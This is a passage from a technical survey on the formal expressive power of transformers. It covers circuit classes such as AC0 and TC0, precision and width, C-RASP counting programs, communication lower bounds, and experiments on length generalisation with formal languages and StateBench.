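The usual base of 10,000 was the worst of the seven on both "ends with a" and "starts with a", but not on "contains ab adjacent", so the best base seems to depend on the task. A base of 10,000 was also the worst in earlier experiments by Xiaoran Liu and colleagues on extending language models to longer texts.

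In Li and Cotterell's experiments on local attention, neither RoPE nor sinusoidal encodings made up for the lack of local heads, and both often made global-only models worse. RoPE helped models that had local windows. Local-only models with windows of two or four failed on "ends with a" and "ends with ab" without an encoding but succeeded with RoPE. The certified range may explain this, although Li and Cotterell do not give this explanation. In a window of four, every competitor is within three positions of the target, so for θ = 1 the closest competing score is always C cos 1, and the gap does not shrink as the string grows.

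## What changes when width or precision grows with the input

The LTL[P] theorem assumes that the transformer's width and number format stay fixed as the input length N grows. Other results cover models in which one or both grow with N. This makes the models stronger, and researchers usually compare them with Boolean circuits rather than automata.

### Turning a transformer into a circuit

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates that takes a fixed number of bits as input and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles only one input length, so recognising a language requires a family of circuits, one for every length.

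A language is in AC0 if a family of circuits with constant depth and polynomial size recognises it using NOT gates, and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. PARITY is in TC0, but Merrick Furst and colleagues proved in 1984 that it is not in AC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that circuits suit transformers better than grammars do, because a transformer also performs a fixed number of highly parallel steps.

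We can bound what a transformer can do on strings of length N by replacing each of its operations with a small circuit. If an operation depends on c log₂ N bits, for some constant c, its truth table has Nᶜ rows. One AND gate for each row and one OR gate for each output bit are enough to compute the operation, so the circuit has constant depth and polynomial size.

The sums in attention are harder because they run over all N positions. If the width also grows polynomially, multiplying a vector by a matrix involves long sums too. The gates we need therefore depend on how hard it is to add many numbers, which depends on how many bits each number has.

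### Constant precision reaches AC0

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* proves that constant-precision transformers of polynomial width can recognise only languages in AC0. These transformers add numbers from left to right, round after each addition and replace any overflow with the largest finite number, B.

A running total of this kind is a finite automaton that cannot count in cycles, so we can build it as a cascade of rewritable bits. A circuit can find the last input that set a bit by checking all positions in parallel for one that sets the bit when no later position does. The cascade's length depends only on the number format, so the circuit's depth stays constant.

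The paper also proves the converse, that these transformers can simulate any AC0 circuit family. The construction has three steps:

1. The position encoding assigns each position a coordinate of its own, and the feedforward network copies the input bit at that position into it.
2. Attention at the last position adds up the vectors from all positions, so a single vector now holds the whole input.
3. The feedforward networks in later layers evaluate the circuit, one layer of gates at a time.

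The overflow rule keeps the weights from rounding to zero in the second step, as weights of 1/N would. If every exponential equals B, the denominator also stays at B, and each weight is B/B = 1. Attention then adds the vectors instead of averaging them.

In the third step, the number of bits determines which gates the network can simulate. To simulate an OR gate, the network adds the inputs and tests whether the total is positive. The total may stop growing at B, but it never returns to 0. To simulate an AND gate, it adds the first input, subtracts 1, adds the second input, subtracts 1, and so on. The result is 0 if every input is 1, and negative otherwise.

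To compute a majority gate, the network can add 1 for each input of 1, subtract 1 for each input of 0, and test whether the total is positive. If the largest number it can store is 3 and the inputs are ten 1s followed by five 0s, the total stops at 3 and then falls to −2, so the test wrongly indicates that most inputs are 0. With about log₂ N bits for N inputs, the total never overflows and the test works.

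These results are non-uniform, meaning that the parameters can differ for each input length and the position encoding can be arbitrary. The upper bound therefore implies that no constant-precision transformer of polynomial width can recognise PARITY under this arithmetic.

### Logarithmic precision reaches TC0

Majority gates can add N binary numbers in constant depth, even if the numbers have a polynomial number of bits. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that log-precision transformers are in log-space-uniform TC0. Log-space-uniform means that a Turing machine with memory proportional to log N can write out the circuit for inputs of length N. They describe a tradeoff in which designing an architecture to run in parallel at large scale probably limits it to problems of this kind.

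Some position encodings let a transformer recognise undecidable languages, so a uniform bound holds only if the encoding is also easy to compute.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof implicitly computes each sum exactly and rounds once at the end. If the model instead rounds after each addition, the automaton argument used for constant precision no longer works, because the automaton would need more states for longer strings and the circuit would become deeper. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues solved this for fixed-point numbers, which are evenly spaced, so a sum needs rounding only when it overflows. Their circuit computes the exact totals up to every position in parallel and finds where the running total last reached its upper or lower limit. It then adds the exact sum of the remaining terms to that limit. In the majority example, the running total is last at its upper limit of 3 after the ten 1s, and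 the remaining terms add up to −5, so the result is 3 − 5 = −2.

They left open whether the TC0 bound also holds for log-precision floating-point numbers with rounding after every step. In the other direction, they proved that log-precision transformers of polynomial width can simulate every TC0 circuit family, again with separate parameters for each input length.

*Transformers in Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) extends the upper bound to a polynomial number of bits, which Chiang acknowledges is far more than anyone could use in practice. He also notes that a logarithmic number of bits is enough to keep the error below 1 divided by a polynomial in N. Logarithmic precision should therefore be enough for a transformer whose exact outputs on accepted and rejected strings differ by more than that.

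### Hard attention stays strictly inside AC0

Unique hard attention does not sum over positions. In a model with a position encoding, each layer has only polynomially many possible vectors, so we can label each one with a logarithmic number of bits. A circuit can find the highest-scoring position by comparing every pair of scores in parallel, and then copy that position's label. Yiding Hao and colleagues proved in 2022 that these transformers recognise only languages in AC0.

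Every language that unique hard attention can recognise is in AC0, but in 2024 Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that AC0 also contains a language that unique hard attention cannot recognise, even with an arbitrary position encoding. They also showed that with suitable encodings it can recognise every regular language in AC0, including (aa)∗. Average hard attention can recognise languages outside AC0 if its precision grows with the input, because it can compare counts.

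### Why AC0 and LTL[P] can both be correct

One theorem shows that fixed-precision transformers recognise exactly the languages in AC0, and another shows that they recognise exactly those definable in LTL[P], but the two theorems describe different models. The AC0 model's width can grow with the input length, and it can use any position encoding and separate parameters for each length. The LTL[P] model has constant width, no position encoding and one set of parameters for all lengths. The theorems also assume different rules for addition and overflow.

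AC0 is still a correct, though loose, upper bound for the LTL[P] model, because every LTL[P] language is star-free and every star-free language is in AC0.

The language aⁿbⁿ shows the effect of this extra freedom. It is not regular, so it is outside LTL[P], but it is in AC0. For an even length N, a single AND gate can check that the first N/2 symbols are a's and the rest are b's. For an odd length, the circuit rejects every input. No counting is needed because each input length has its own circuit, with the midpoint built in.

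A position encoding that depends on the input length can supply the same information. One coordinate can be 1 in the first half of the string and 0 in the second, and another can indicate whether the length is even. A transformer of constant width and precision can then recognise the language by checking that the length is even, that the first half contains no b and that the second half contains no a.

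### Logarithmic width, padding and loops

A model of constant width and precision has only finitely many vectors, so it cannot give every position in a long string a different one. For that, the number of bits per value times the width must be at least log₂ N. A logarithmic width is enough even at constant precision. (A width of 768 with 16-bit numbers already provides 12,288 bits, so this limit never matters for practical lengths.)

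Zhiyuan Li and colleagues show how a head can use these bits to find a single position. Each query holds the binary digits of the target position, and each key holds the digits of its own position. For each digit, the score gains B if the query and key agree or loses B if they differ, then loses another B either way. The running total cannot go above B or below −B. The table shows this total when the target is position 5, which is 101 in binary.

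| Key | First digit | Second digit | Third digit | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (101) | B, then 0 | B, then 0 | B, then 0 | 0 |
| 4 (100) | B, then 0 | B, then 0 | −B, then −B | −B |
| 1 (001) | −B, then −B | 0, then −B | 0, then −B | −B |

After one mismatch, the total is −B at the end of every later digit. Since exp(−B) rounds to zero, the requested position gets all the weight.

Transformers with a constant number of layers and logarithmic width still cannot recognise every language in AC0. A circuit whose size is some fixed power of N can simulate any such transformer. But for any given power of N, AC0 contains languages that need more gates than that, as Zhiyuan Li and colleagues show by counting the possible functions and the possible circuits.

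Padding makes up for the missing workspace by adding blank symbols after the input, each of which gives the transformer another position where it can store and process information. London and Kanade proved in 2025 that with constant precision, logarithmic width and polynomially many blanks, transformers recognise exactly the languages in log-space-uniform AC0.

Svete, Merrill and Sabharwal, in *The Exact Expressive Power of Fixed-Precision Looped Padded Transformers*, also let the depth grow by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. Transformers that loop about (log N)ᵈ times, for some whole number d ≥ 1, recognise exactly the languages in log-space-uniform ACᵈ. Circuits in this class use the same gates as those in AC0, but their depth can be proportional to (log N)ᵈ.

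The upper bound follows from the result for padding. Each pass through the block is a constant-depth circuit, and repeating the block stacks these circuits. For the lower bound, Svete and colleagues use the problem of evaluating a given ACᵈ circuit on a given input. Any language in the class reduces to this problem using only logarithmic memory. They prove that log N loops are enough for such a reduction and (log N)ᵈ loops are enough to evaluate the resulting circuit.

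A separate transformer handles each input length, but a machine with logarithmic memory must be able to construct each one. A second such machine computes the position encoding, which can include the digits of the position and the results of divisions. Svete and colleagues stress that the encoding matters because it supplies arithmetic that the fixed-precision transformer could not do itself.

The table compares the exact results so far. In the last two rows, the encoding must be computable in logarithmic memory.

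| Result | Bits per value | Width | Position encoding | Extra resources | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Cotterell | constant | constant | none | none | LTL[P] |
| Zhiyuan Li and colleagues | constant | polynomial | any | none | AC0 |
| Zhiyuan Li and colleagues | logarithmic | polynomial | any | none | TC0 |
| London and Kanade | constant | logarithmic | restricted | padding | uniform AC0 |
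| Svete and colleagues | constant | logarithmic | restricted | padding and loops | uniform ACᵈ |

With log precision and the same padding and looping, the corresponding class is TCᵈ, which adds majority gates. TC⁰ is known to be larger than AC⁰. Researchers believe the same holds for larger d but have not proved it. More looping can make up for the lower precision, because every TCᵈ language is also in ACᵈ⁺¹.

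Looping also lets fixed-precision transformers recognise PARITY. We can find the parity of 1,000 symbols in about 10 rounds by combining neighbouring pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that about log N loops are enough to recognise any regular language on strings of length N, without padding. Unlike transformers with a constant number of layers, however, these models do more sequential computation on longer strings.

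### Counting with C-RASP

The circuit results rely heavily on position encodings. Without a position encoding, a constant-width transformer can still use attention to count if it has higher precision. *Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduced the programming language C-RASP to describe this ability.

A C-RASP program is a list of operations that each produce a value at every position i of the input string. Some values are true or false, such as "the symbol here is a", and the program can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Others are whole numbers. The basic counting operation, written #[j ≤ i] P(j), gives the number of positions up to and including i where P is true. A program can add and subtract counts, compare them, and choose between two counts based on a condition. It accepts the string if its last operation is true at the last position.

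This program recognises aⁿbⁿ. It combines parts of the programs that Yang and Chiang give for a∗b∗ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ:

1. A(i) := #[j ≤ i] "the symbol at j is a"
2. B(i) := #[j ≤ i] "the symbol at j is b"
3. V(i) := "the symbol at i is a" and B(i) ≥ 1
4. E(i) := #[j ≤ i] V(j)
5. Accept(i) := E(i) = 0 and A(i) = B(i)

V marks an error wherever an a comes after a b, and E counts the errors. The table traces the program on a member and on a non-member with equal numbers of a's and b's.

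| | aabb: a | a | b | b | abab: a | b | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| V | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |

A similar program recognises balanced brackets of unlimited depth by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal and that no prefix has more closing brackets than opening ones. C-RASP also includes everything in LTL[P], because Pψ means that the number of earlier positions satisfying ψ is at least 1.

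PARITY is outside C-RASP, as we can see from strings made only of b's. On these strings, "the symbol here is b" is always true. Once a condition stays true, the count of positions where it holds goes up by 1 at each step, and once it stays false, the count stops changing. Any sum or difference of such counts eventually changes by a constant amount per step, so a comparison between them eventually settles on one answer. This applies to every operation in the program, whereas PARITY would require an answer that alternates forever.

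C-RASP also seems unable to define some simpler languages. Yang and Chiang doubted that it could define "contains aa", which is star-free. If it cannot, C-RASP and the star-free languages are incomparable, because C-RASP can define balanced brackets of unlimited depth, which are not star-free.

### Why C-RASP is an upper bound

Yang and Chiang proved that C-RASP can simulate any fixed-precision soft-attention transformer with future masking and no position encoding. To handle sinusoidal encodings, they add tests of the position's remainder. The version of the argument in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* shows clearly how counts can replace attention.

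As in the LTL[P] proof, we consider each possible query separately. Every position then contributes a fixed-precision number to each sum, and we can add these numbers by counting the 1s in each binary place. Suppose three positions contribute 3, 1 and 2, which are 11, 01 and 10 in binary. Two of them have a 1 in the ones place and two have a 1 in the twos place, so the sum is 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6. The number of digits is fixed, so a program needs only a fixed number of counts, however long the string is.

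Attention then divides the numerator by the denominator. We can find each digit of the quotient by long division, which only requires comparing fixed multiples of the two sums. For example, with a positive denominator, the quotient is at least 1/2 exactly when twice the numerator is at least the denominator. We can compute the rest of the layer with finite lookup tables.

For Li and Cotterell's model, this upper bound is looser than LTL[P], because the attention weights vanish before the model can compare large counts.

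### What precision the converse needs

To run a C-RASP program, a transformer has to compare counts, but attention returns averages. With equal scores, a beginning-of-string symbol, and the value 1 at each a and −1 at each b, a head that includes its own position returns this at position i:

(number of a's − number of b's) / (i + 1)

The sign of this fraction shows which count is larger. On a string with 1,000,000 a's and 1,000,001 b's, the fraction is −1/2,000,002, which the model must distinguish from 0. Precision that grows logarithmically with the length of the string is enough for this.

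In attention, the model in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* rounds each term of the numerator and denominator, computes both sums exactly, and then rounds their quotient. It always rounds down, so any negative fraction, however close to 0, becomes at most −2⁻ˢ, where s is the number of binary digits after the point. A count that falls short by 1 therefore gives a negative result at every input length. Rounding to the nearest value would turn that result into 0 on long enough inputs, and this step of the proof would fail.

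With these conventions, transformers with k layers recognise exactly the same languages as C-RASP programs whose counting operations are nested at most k deep, provided that the transformer's input starts with a beginning-of-string symbol. The program for aⁿbⁿ has depth 2 because E counts errors that depend on the count B. The transformer's width does not have to grow with the string. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) gives an upper bound of two coordinates per program variable, plus a constant.

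*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* also proves that adding layers always adds power. Its test languages consist of strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a. For example, aabba has three blocks. Given a string with k + 3 blocks, a program must decide at each position whether the last block has begun. The shallowest programs that can do this have depth k + 1.

The proof treats a string as a path on a grid, with the number of a's so far on one axis and the number of b's so far on the other. An innermost comparison, such as "twice the a's is at most three times the b's", divides the grid along a straight line. There are finitely many such lines, so a large enough grid contains a large rectangle that none of them crosses. If we fix the beginning and end of the string so that the middle of the path stays inside this rectangle, the innermost comparisons are constant there,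 and we can remove one level of counting. Repeating this leaves a program of depth 1, which depends on how many a's and b's are in the middle but not on their order. Since the task depends on that order, no program of depth k can solve it.

Researchers also use C-RASP to predict which languages trained transformers will generalise on, because its syntax is simple and one set of parameters covers all input lengths.

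### PARITY with the encoding n/N

A position encoding can also let a transformer recognise languages that C-RASP cannot express. Chiang and Cholak built an unmasked soft-attention transformer that recognises PARITY. Its encoding gives position n the fraction n/N and a flag for whether n is even.

Suppose a string of length N contains k b's. The first layer averages over all positions and obtains k/N at each one. Each position n compares this with n/N, and the two match only at position k. The second layer reads the flag at that position, which shows whether k is even. If k is 0, no position matches and the answer is "even". On abbab, N is 5 and k is 3, so position 3 matches and its flag is "odd".

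Neighbouring fractions differ by 1/N, so the comparison needs about log₂ N bits. At fixed precision, many neighbouring fractions would round to the same value, and the model could not distinguish position k from those near it. The construction is therefore consistent with the AC0 bound, which rules out PARITY at constant precision for every encoding.

### How many bits a fixed length needs

All these classes describe languages whose strings can grow without limit. Any language restricted to one length is finite and therefore in LTL[P], so the useful question at a fixed length is how large or precise the transformer has to be. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) answers this for testing whether two m-bit strings, y and z, are equal.

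A transformer with one layer, one attention head and a single number as its value at each position can provably test strings of 2p − 1 bits for equality with p bits of fixed-point precision, but not with p − 1. For example, it can compare strings of 15 bits with 8 bits of precision, but not with 7.

The result assumes that y, read as a binary number, is never greater than z. It also uses an input layout that repeats some bits and adds blanks. With a plainer layout, the threshold is less exact. For strings of 2p − 3 bits, p bits of precision are enough but p − 2 are not.

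The lower bound comes from communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to compute something together. Alice has y and Bob has z, and only Alice can send a message. If she sends fewer than m bits, two different strings y₁ < y₂ must produce the same message, because there are 2ᵐ possible strings and fewer messages. If Bob has y₂, he cannot tell whether Alice has the same string or y₁. Alice must therefore send at least m bits.

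A transformer that solves the task would give them a way to communicate:

1. Alice computes the softmax numerator and denominator over her tokens, which come first in the input.
2. She sends both totals to Bob, using p bits for each.
3. Bob adds the terms from his own tokens, divides, and applies the feedforward network to get the answer.

This takes 2p bits, so 2p must be at least m. If m = 2p − 1, a precision of p − 1 bits allows only 2p − 2 bits of communication, which is one too few.

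The proof's count of 2p bits omits the location of the binary point, which the paper's "fixed-point" format allows to vary from one number to the next. Sending the location could add up to about log₂ p bits per number. The argument still shows that precision must grow in proportion to m, but a threshold of exactly one bit requires both players to know where the point is.

The construction for the upper bound uses the same two totals. The numerator compares the first halves of the strings y and z, and the denominator compares their second halves. With p = 3 and m = 5, the first half has three bits and the second has two. The numerator is the first half of y minus the first half of z, plus 1. It equals 1 if the first halves match and is at most 0 otherwise, since y cannot be greater than z. The denominator is the inverted second half of y plus the second half of z. If both second halves are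 10, the total is 01 + 10 = 11, the largest value available. If z has 11 instead, the total overflows. The feedforward network can recognise the one quotient that means both halves match.

With H heads and d-dimensional values, Alice would send H(d + 1) numbers, so the bound becomes H(d + 1)p ≥ m. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers with H = 2 and d = 4, which makes the bound 10p ≥ m. They trained the models in 32-bit arithmetic, where average accuracy was at least 99.6%, and then reduced the precision. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs, where guessing would score 50%.

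| Precision | 10p | Accuracy, m = 15 | Accuracy, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 bits | 120 | 99.99% | 94.95% |
| 8 bits | 80 | 100.00% | 94.21% |
| 6 bits | 60 | 86.49% | 71.24% |
| 4 bits | 40 | 72.44% | 58.72% |

Chakrabarti and colleagues regard these results as support for the theory, but the match is weak. For m = 100, the bound allows a perfect model at 12 bits and rules one out at 8, yet accuracy fell by less than one percentage point from 12 bits to 8 and varied far more between runs. For m = 15, the bound allows a perfect model at every precision in the table, but accuracy still fell sharply at 6 and 4 bits. Rounding a trained model's weights can damage it well before the precision is too low for any model to do the task perfectly.

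Communication arguments are much harder to apply to several layers, because later layers mix information from both players at every position. In 2025, Lijie Chen and colleagues applied them to multi-layer transformers with future masking, showing that composing k + 1 functions in sequence requires width polynomial in N with k layers, but only a power of log N with k + 1 layers. For transformers without a mask, Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that similar limits would imply new lower bounds on constant-depth circuits with symmetric gates, where current proof techniques do not work.

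## What trained transformers do on these languages

The theorems do not establish whether training produces the parameters that a language needs, so researchers also train transformers on formal languages to see which ones they learn. They usually train on short strings and test on much longer ones, because a model can learn patterns that work only at the lengths it has seen. Answering correctly on strings longer than any in training is called length generalisation.

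### Train short, test long

Most recent experiments follow the design that Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues used in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022). They trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks with strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They reported the best of 10 random seeds, because a single success shows that an architecture can learn a task. They counted an average accuracy of 90% as success.

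These tasks required an output string, such as the input reversed, rather than a decision on whether the input belonged to a language. The score was the share of correct output symbols. Delétang and colleagues avoided recognition because there is no general way to build a finite set of non-members good enough for training. On parity, where the output is a single symbol and guessing scores 50%, the best transformer across five position-encoding options scored 52.0%. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a stored memory at each symbol, scored 100%.

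In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) changed the task to match the theorems, so that the model reads a string and accepts or rejects it. To generate a non-member, they either draw a random string or make a few random edits to a member, with equal probability. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one symbol. They then discard any string that is in the language. The edited strings matter because random ones are often too easy to reject. Almost every random string of 40 a's and b's contains aa or bb many times, so a model could reject it without having learned (ab)∗ precisely.

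The experiments also used two validation sets, which influence the learning rate, when training stops and which version of the model is kept. One set has strings of at most 40 symbols, like the training set, so nothing in the data favours a rule that also works on longer strings, and the results show which rule the architecture tends towards by itself. The other has strings of up to 80 symbols, which give some guidance towards a more general rule, so those results are better evidence of what the architecture can learn at all.

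The table gives accuracy on strings of up to 500 symbols for five-layer transformers with about 64,000 parameters and sinusoidal position encodings. Each mean is over 10 runs with the best-performing training objective, and each best score is the highest of 40 runs.

| Language | Transformer, mean (validation to 40) | Transformer, best (validation to 80) | LSTM, best (validation to 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
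| Starts with 1 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| First and last symbols equal | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| More 1s than 0s | 97% | just under 100% | 100% |
| Repetitions of 01 | 72% | 86% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets, two types, depth at most 3 | 70% | 82% | 98% |
| PARITY | 56% | 60% | 100% |

The transformer succeeds on two languages outside LTL[P]. "First and last symbols equal" is easier in Butoi and colleagues' setup than in the theorem's model, because they read the answer at the last ordinary symbol. "More 1s than 0s" is not even regular, and recognising it requires comparing two counts.

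For repetitions of 01 and for the brackets, they also measured the smallest number of edits that would turn each non-member into a member. The transformer did worst on strings only one or two edits away, although its training data contained many strings with few edits.

### Twelve languages, fifteen runs each

Li and Cotterell checked their theorem with this kind of test, using a transformer that matched its assumptions, including the lack of a position encoding, and ran in 32-bit arithmetic. The transformer had five layers and a width of 64. They trained it on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on 512 strings at each length from 41 to 500, with 15 runs from five random seeds and three learning rates. They later used the same set-up for local attention. Training took a million steps, each on 128 strings. For comparison, they trained an LSTM with 256 hidden units in the same way.

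They counted a language as learned only if at least one run made no errors. An automaton either recognises a language or does not, so they took accuracy below 100% as a sign that the model had learned an approximation or a shortcut.

The table groups the languages by the smallest class in their hierarchy that contains them.

| Class | Language | Transformer, best | Transformer, mean | LSTM, best | LSTM, mean |
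|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | aⁿbⁿ | 83.3% | 53.6% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Regular | PARITY | 52.1% | 50.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Star-free | Balanced brackets, depth at most 2 | 83.4% | 64.2% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Star-free | (ab)∗ | 87.7% | 71.5% | 100% | 88.8% |
| Star-free | Contains ab adjacent | 62.1% | 57.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-variable | Last-a language | 90.0% | 71.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-variable | Ends with b | 64.8% | 57.3% | 100% | 100% |
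| LTL[P] | Contains a and later b | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 99.7% |
| LTL[P] | Contains a | 100% | 88.8% | 100% | 93.0% |
| LTL[P] | Two-stage first-a language | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LTL[P] | First-a language | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| LTL[P] | Starts with b | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |

The transformer had a perfect run on all five LTL[P] languages and on none of the other seven. The LSTM had a perfect run on all twelve, so the training data were sufficient for at least one architecture.

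The first-a and last-a languages, the mirrored pair described earlier, restrict the b's on either side of the first or last a. The automaton for the last-a language has three states, one more than the automaton for the first-a language, which might have made the comparison unfair. Li and Cotterell therefore added a two-stage version of the first-a language, whose automaton also has three states. Transformers learned this version perfectly in all 15 runs.

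The averages show that training is less reliable than the best runs suggest. On "contains a", some runs failed even though the language is in LTL[P] and other runs learned it perfectly. The conclusion also depends on the 100% threshold. The best run on the last-a language scored 90.0%, which would have counted as a success under Delétang and colleagues' rule.

### Building the non-members

A perfect score shows only that a model can separate the members and non-members in the test. Li and Cotterell made many of their strings deliberately hard to classify:

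| Language | Non-members in the test |
|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | one a or one b too few |
| PARITY | an odd number of b's |
| (ab)∗ and balanced brackets | a member with one symbol flipped |
| Contains ab adjacent | no ab anywhere |
| Contains a | no a anywhere |
| Contains a and later b | no a with a b after it |
| First-a and last-a languages | one incorrect symbol |
| Starts with b, ends with b | a different first or last symbol |

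For "contains a" and "contains ab adjacent", they also restricted the members to strings with exactly one a and exactly one ab, respectively. Without that restriction, most members would be easy to identify. A random string of 41 symbols over three letters contains ab more than 99% of the time, usually in several places.

Some of these choices allow shortcuts, which the paper does not discuss but its description implies. Every string in aⁿbⁿ has even length, so removing one symbol always gives a string of odd length. An LSTM could therefore score 100% by tracking whether the length is odd or even, so its perfect score does not show that it learned to compare the two counts.

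Another shortcut available to the transformer was to compare the number of a's with the number of b's. These numbers are equal in every member of aⁿbⁿ, (ab)∗ and the bracket language. Deleting or flipping one symbol always makes them unequal, so the tests contain no strings like abba, which has equal numbers but is not in (ab)∗. The head described earlier, which averages 1 for each a and −1 for each b, could therefore separate the test strings. At the end of the string, its output is 0 for a member, apart from tiny rounding errors, and at least 1/499 in absolute value for a non-member. A 32-bit format easily distinguishes these values.

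The trained transformers did not reliably learn this solution, and their best scores on the three languages were between 83% and 88%. Li and Cotterell note that no test string was long enough for attention weights to round to zero. The architecture could therefore have passed all three tests at these lengths, so the failures came from training.

### Next-symbol prediction and internal states

Li and Cotterell also trained transformers as language models on the last-a language and the two versions of the first-a language. They counted a predicted symbol as correct if the language's automaton allowed it at that point.

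| Language | Best accuracy per symbol | Mean accuracy per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| First-a | 100% | 98.6% |
| Two-stage first-a | 100% | 98.9% |
| Last-a | 98.3% | 73.6% |

Even with 98.3% accuracy per symbol, fewer than one in five strings of 100 symbols would be free of errors if the errors were independent.

They then looked for the automaton's current state inside the trained models. At each position, they joined the outputs of all the attention and feedforward steps into one vector. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the state from this vector. The probe reduced the vector to two dimensions, so the states could be plotted, and then separated the states with straight lines.

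For both first-a languages, the states formed separate groups. For the last-a language, the groups overlapped, and even a nonlinear probe did not identify the state perfectly. This fits the prediction errors, since the symbols allowed next depend on the state.

### Transformers that learned to count

Earlier experiments gave a different result for aⁿbⁿ. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained small transformers on 27 languages. The models usually had one or two layers and a width of at most 32, and some had no position encoding.

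The models were given only strings that belong to the language. After each symbol, a model had to predict which symbols could come next and whether the string could end there. A string counted as correct only if every prediction was right, so scores near zero are common and 50% is not chance level. Each reported score is the average of the five best model configurations.

The table shows results for models without position encodings, using this article's letters for the symbols.

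| Language | Longest training string | Accuracy up to that length | Longest test string | Accuracy in the longest test range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100 | 100% | 300 | 100% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 150 | 100% | 450 | 100% |
| Balanced brackets, any depth | 50 | 100% | 150 | 100% |
| (ab)∗ | 50 | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| Balanced brackets, depth at most 2 | 100 | 7.8% | 200 | 0.4% |
| Last symbol other than c is a, over {a, b, c} | 50 | 74.2% | 100 | 35.6% |
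| PARITY | 50 | 22.0% | 100 | 0.0% |

Li and Cotterell suggest that their result on counting differs from Bhattamishra and colleagues' because they tested longer strings. Absolute length cannot explain much of the difference, since Bhattamishra and colleagues tested aⁿbⁿcⁿ on strings of up to 450 symbols, close to Li and Cotterell's limit of 500. The studies differ far more in the ratio of test length to training length, which went up to 3 for Bhattamishra and colleagues and 12.5 for Li and Cotterell.

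The tasks also differ, because a model given only members of the language never has to reject a malformed string. For (ab)∗, the current symbol alone determines what can come next, because only b can follow a, and either a or the end of the string can follow b. A model can therefore get a perfect score without using attention, so this result does not conflict with Li and Cotterell's 87.7%.

Predicting the end of a string in aⁿbⁿ, however, requires comparing two counts. Bhattamishra and colleagues found evidence that their models made such comparisons. They examined a model trained on a language with two types of bracket, in which each type must balance separately but the two may overlap. The model spread its attention almost evenly over the string, and the attention output had a correlation of about 0.99 with the number of unclosed brackets of each type divided by the length so far. This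 is the same averaging method that would have passed Li and Cotterell's tests.

Adding position encodings made counting generalise worse. On the longest strings in aⁿbⁿcⁿ, accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3% with absolute encodings and 22.0% with relative ones.

The results for regular languages agree closely with LTL[P]. The models without position encodings were perfect at all tested lengths on five of the study's 18 regular languages. Four of these are in LTL[P], and the fifth is (ab)∗, where the current symbol is enough to determine what can come next. The models failed on the other 13, none of which is in LTL[P]. This comparison is new, because researchers did not use LTL[P] to analyse transformers until later.

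Bhattamishra and colleagues had proposed a different boundary. They ranked star-free languages by how deeply their expressions must nest concatenation, and suggested that transformers generalise on those at the first level. But on one first-level language, the binary strings without three 0s in a row, their models without position encodings scored 24.1% even at training lengths. That language is not definable in LTL[P], which is consistent with the low score.

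### State tracking without intermediate tokens

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison to larger models and much longer inputs. It introduces StateBench, a benchmark in which a model reads a list of assignments to variables and gives their final values. Its four levels of difficulty correspond to classes of regular language. At the easiest level, every later assignment to a variable repeats its initial value, so any mention of the variable gives the answer.

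The benchmark's four levels are all variations of one generated sequence of assignments, so the number of variables and the positions of the assignments stay the same. The models had 275 million parameters and were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments, then tested on up to 64,000. The recurrent models were versions of Gated DeltaNet, which updates a matrix of stored values at each step. None of the models wrote out any working before the answer.

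| Assignments | Corresponding class | Transformers | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constants that never change | LTL[P] | learned at training lengths, worse beyond | perfect at all lengths |
| Overwriting with a new value | Star-free | learned at training lengths, worse beyond | perfect at all lengths |
| Adding to the current value, modulo a fixed number | Regular, with modular counting | failed beyond training lengths | perfect at all lengths |
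| Swapping two variables | All regular languages | not fully learned even at training lengths | perfect at training lengths, partial success beyond |

On the two easier levels, transformers without position encodings began to fail as soon as sequences exceeded the training length, while those with RoPE began to fail at about 10 times that length. The results for constants differ from Li and Cotterell's, where small transformers without position encodings had perfect runs on every LTL[P] language up to 12.5 times the training length. StateBench may require a model to report up to 16 values rather than simply accept or reject. Still, its results show that training may not reliably produce a transformer that generalises on a task, even when the task corresponds to LTL[P].

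The study also tested language models trained on ordinary text but not on StateBench. These models chose the final state from five options, so guessing would score 20%. Two of them were 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, one a transformer and the other a hybrid of attention and Gated DeltaNet. Both did well on constants and scored about 90% on overwriting. Every model scored at chance on swaps, even on short sequences.

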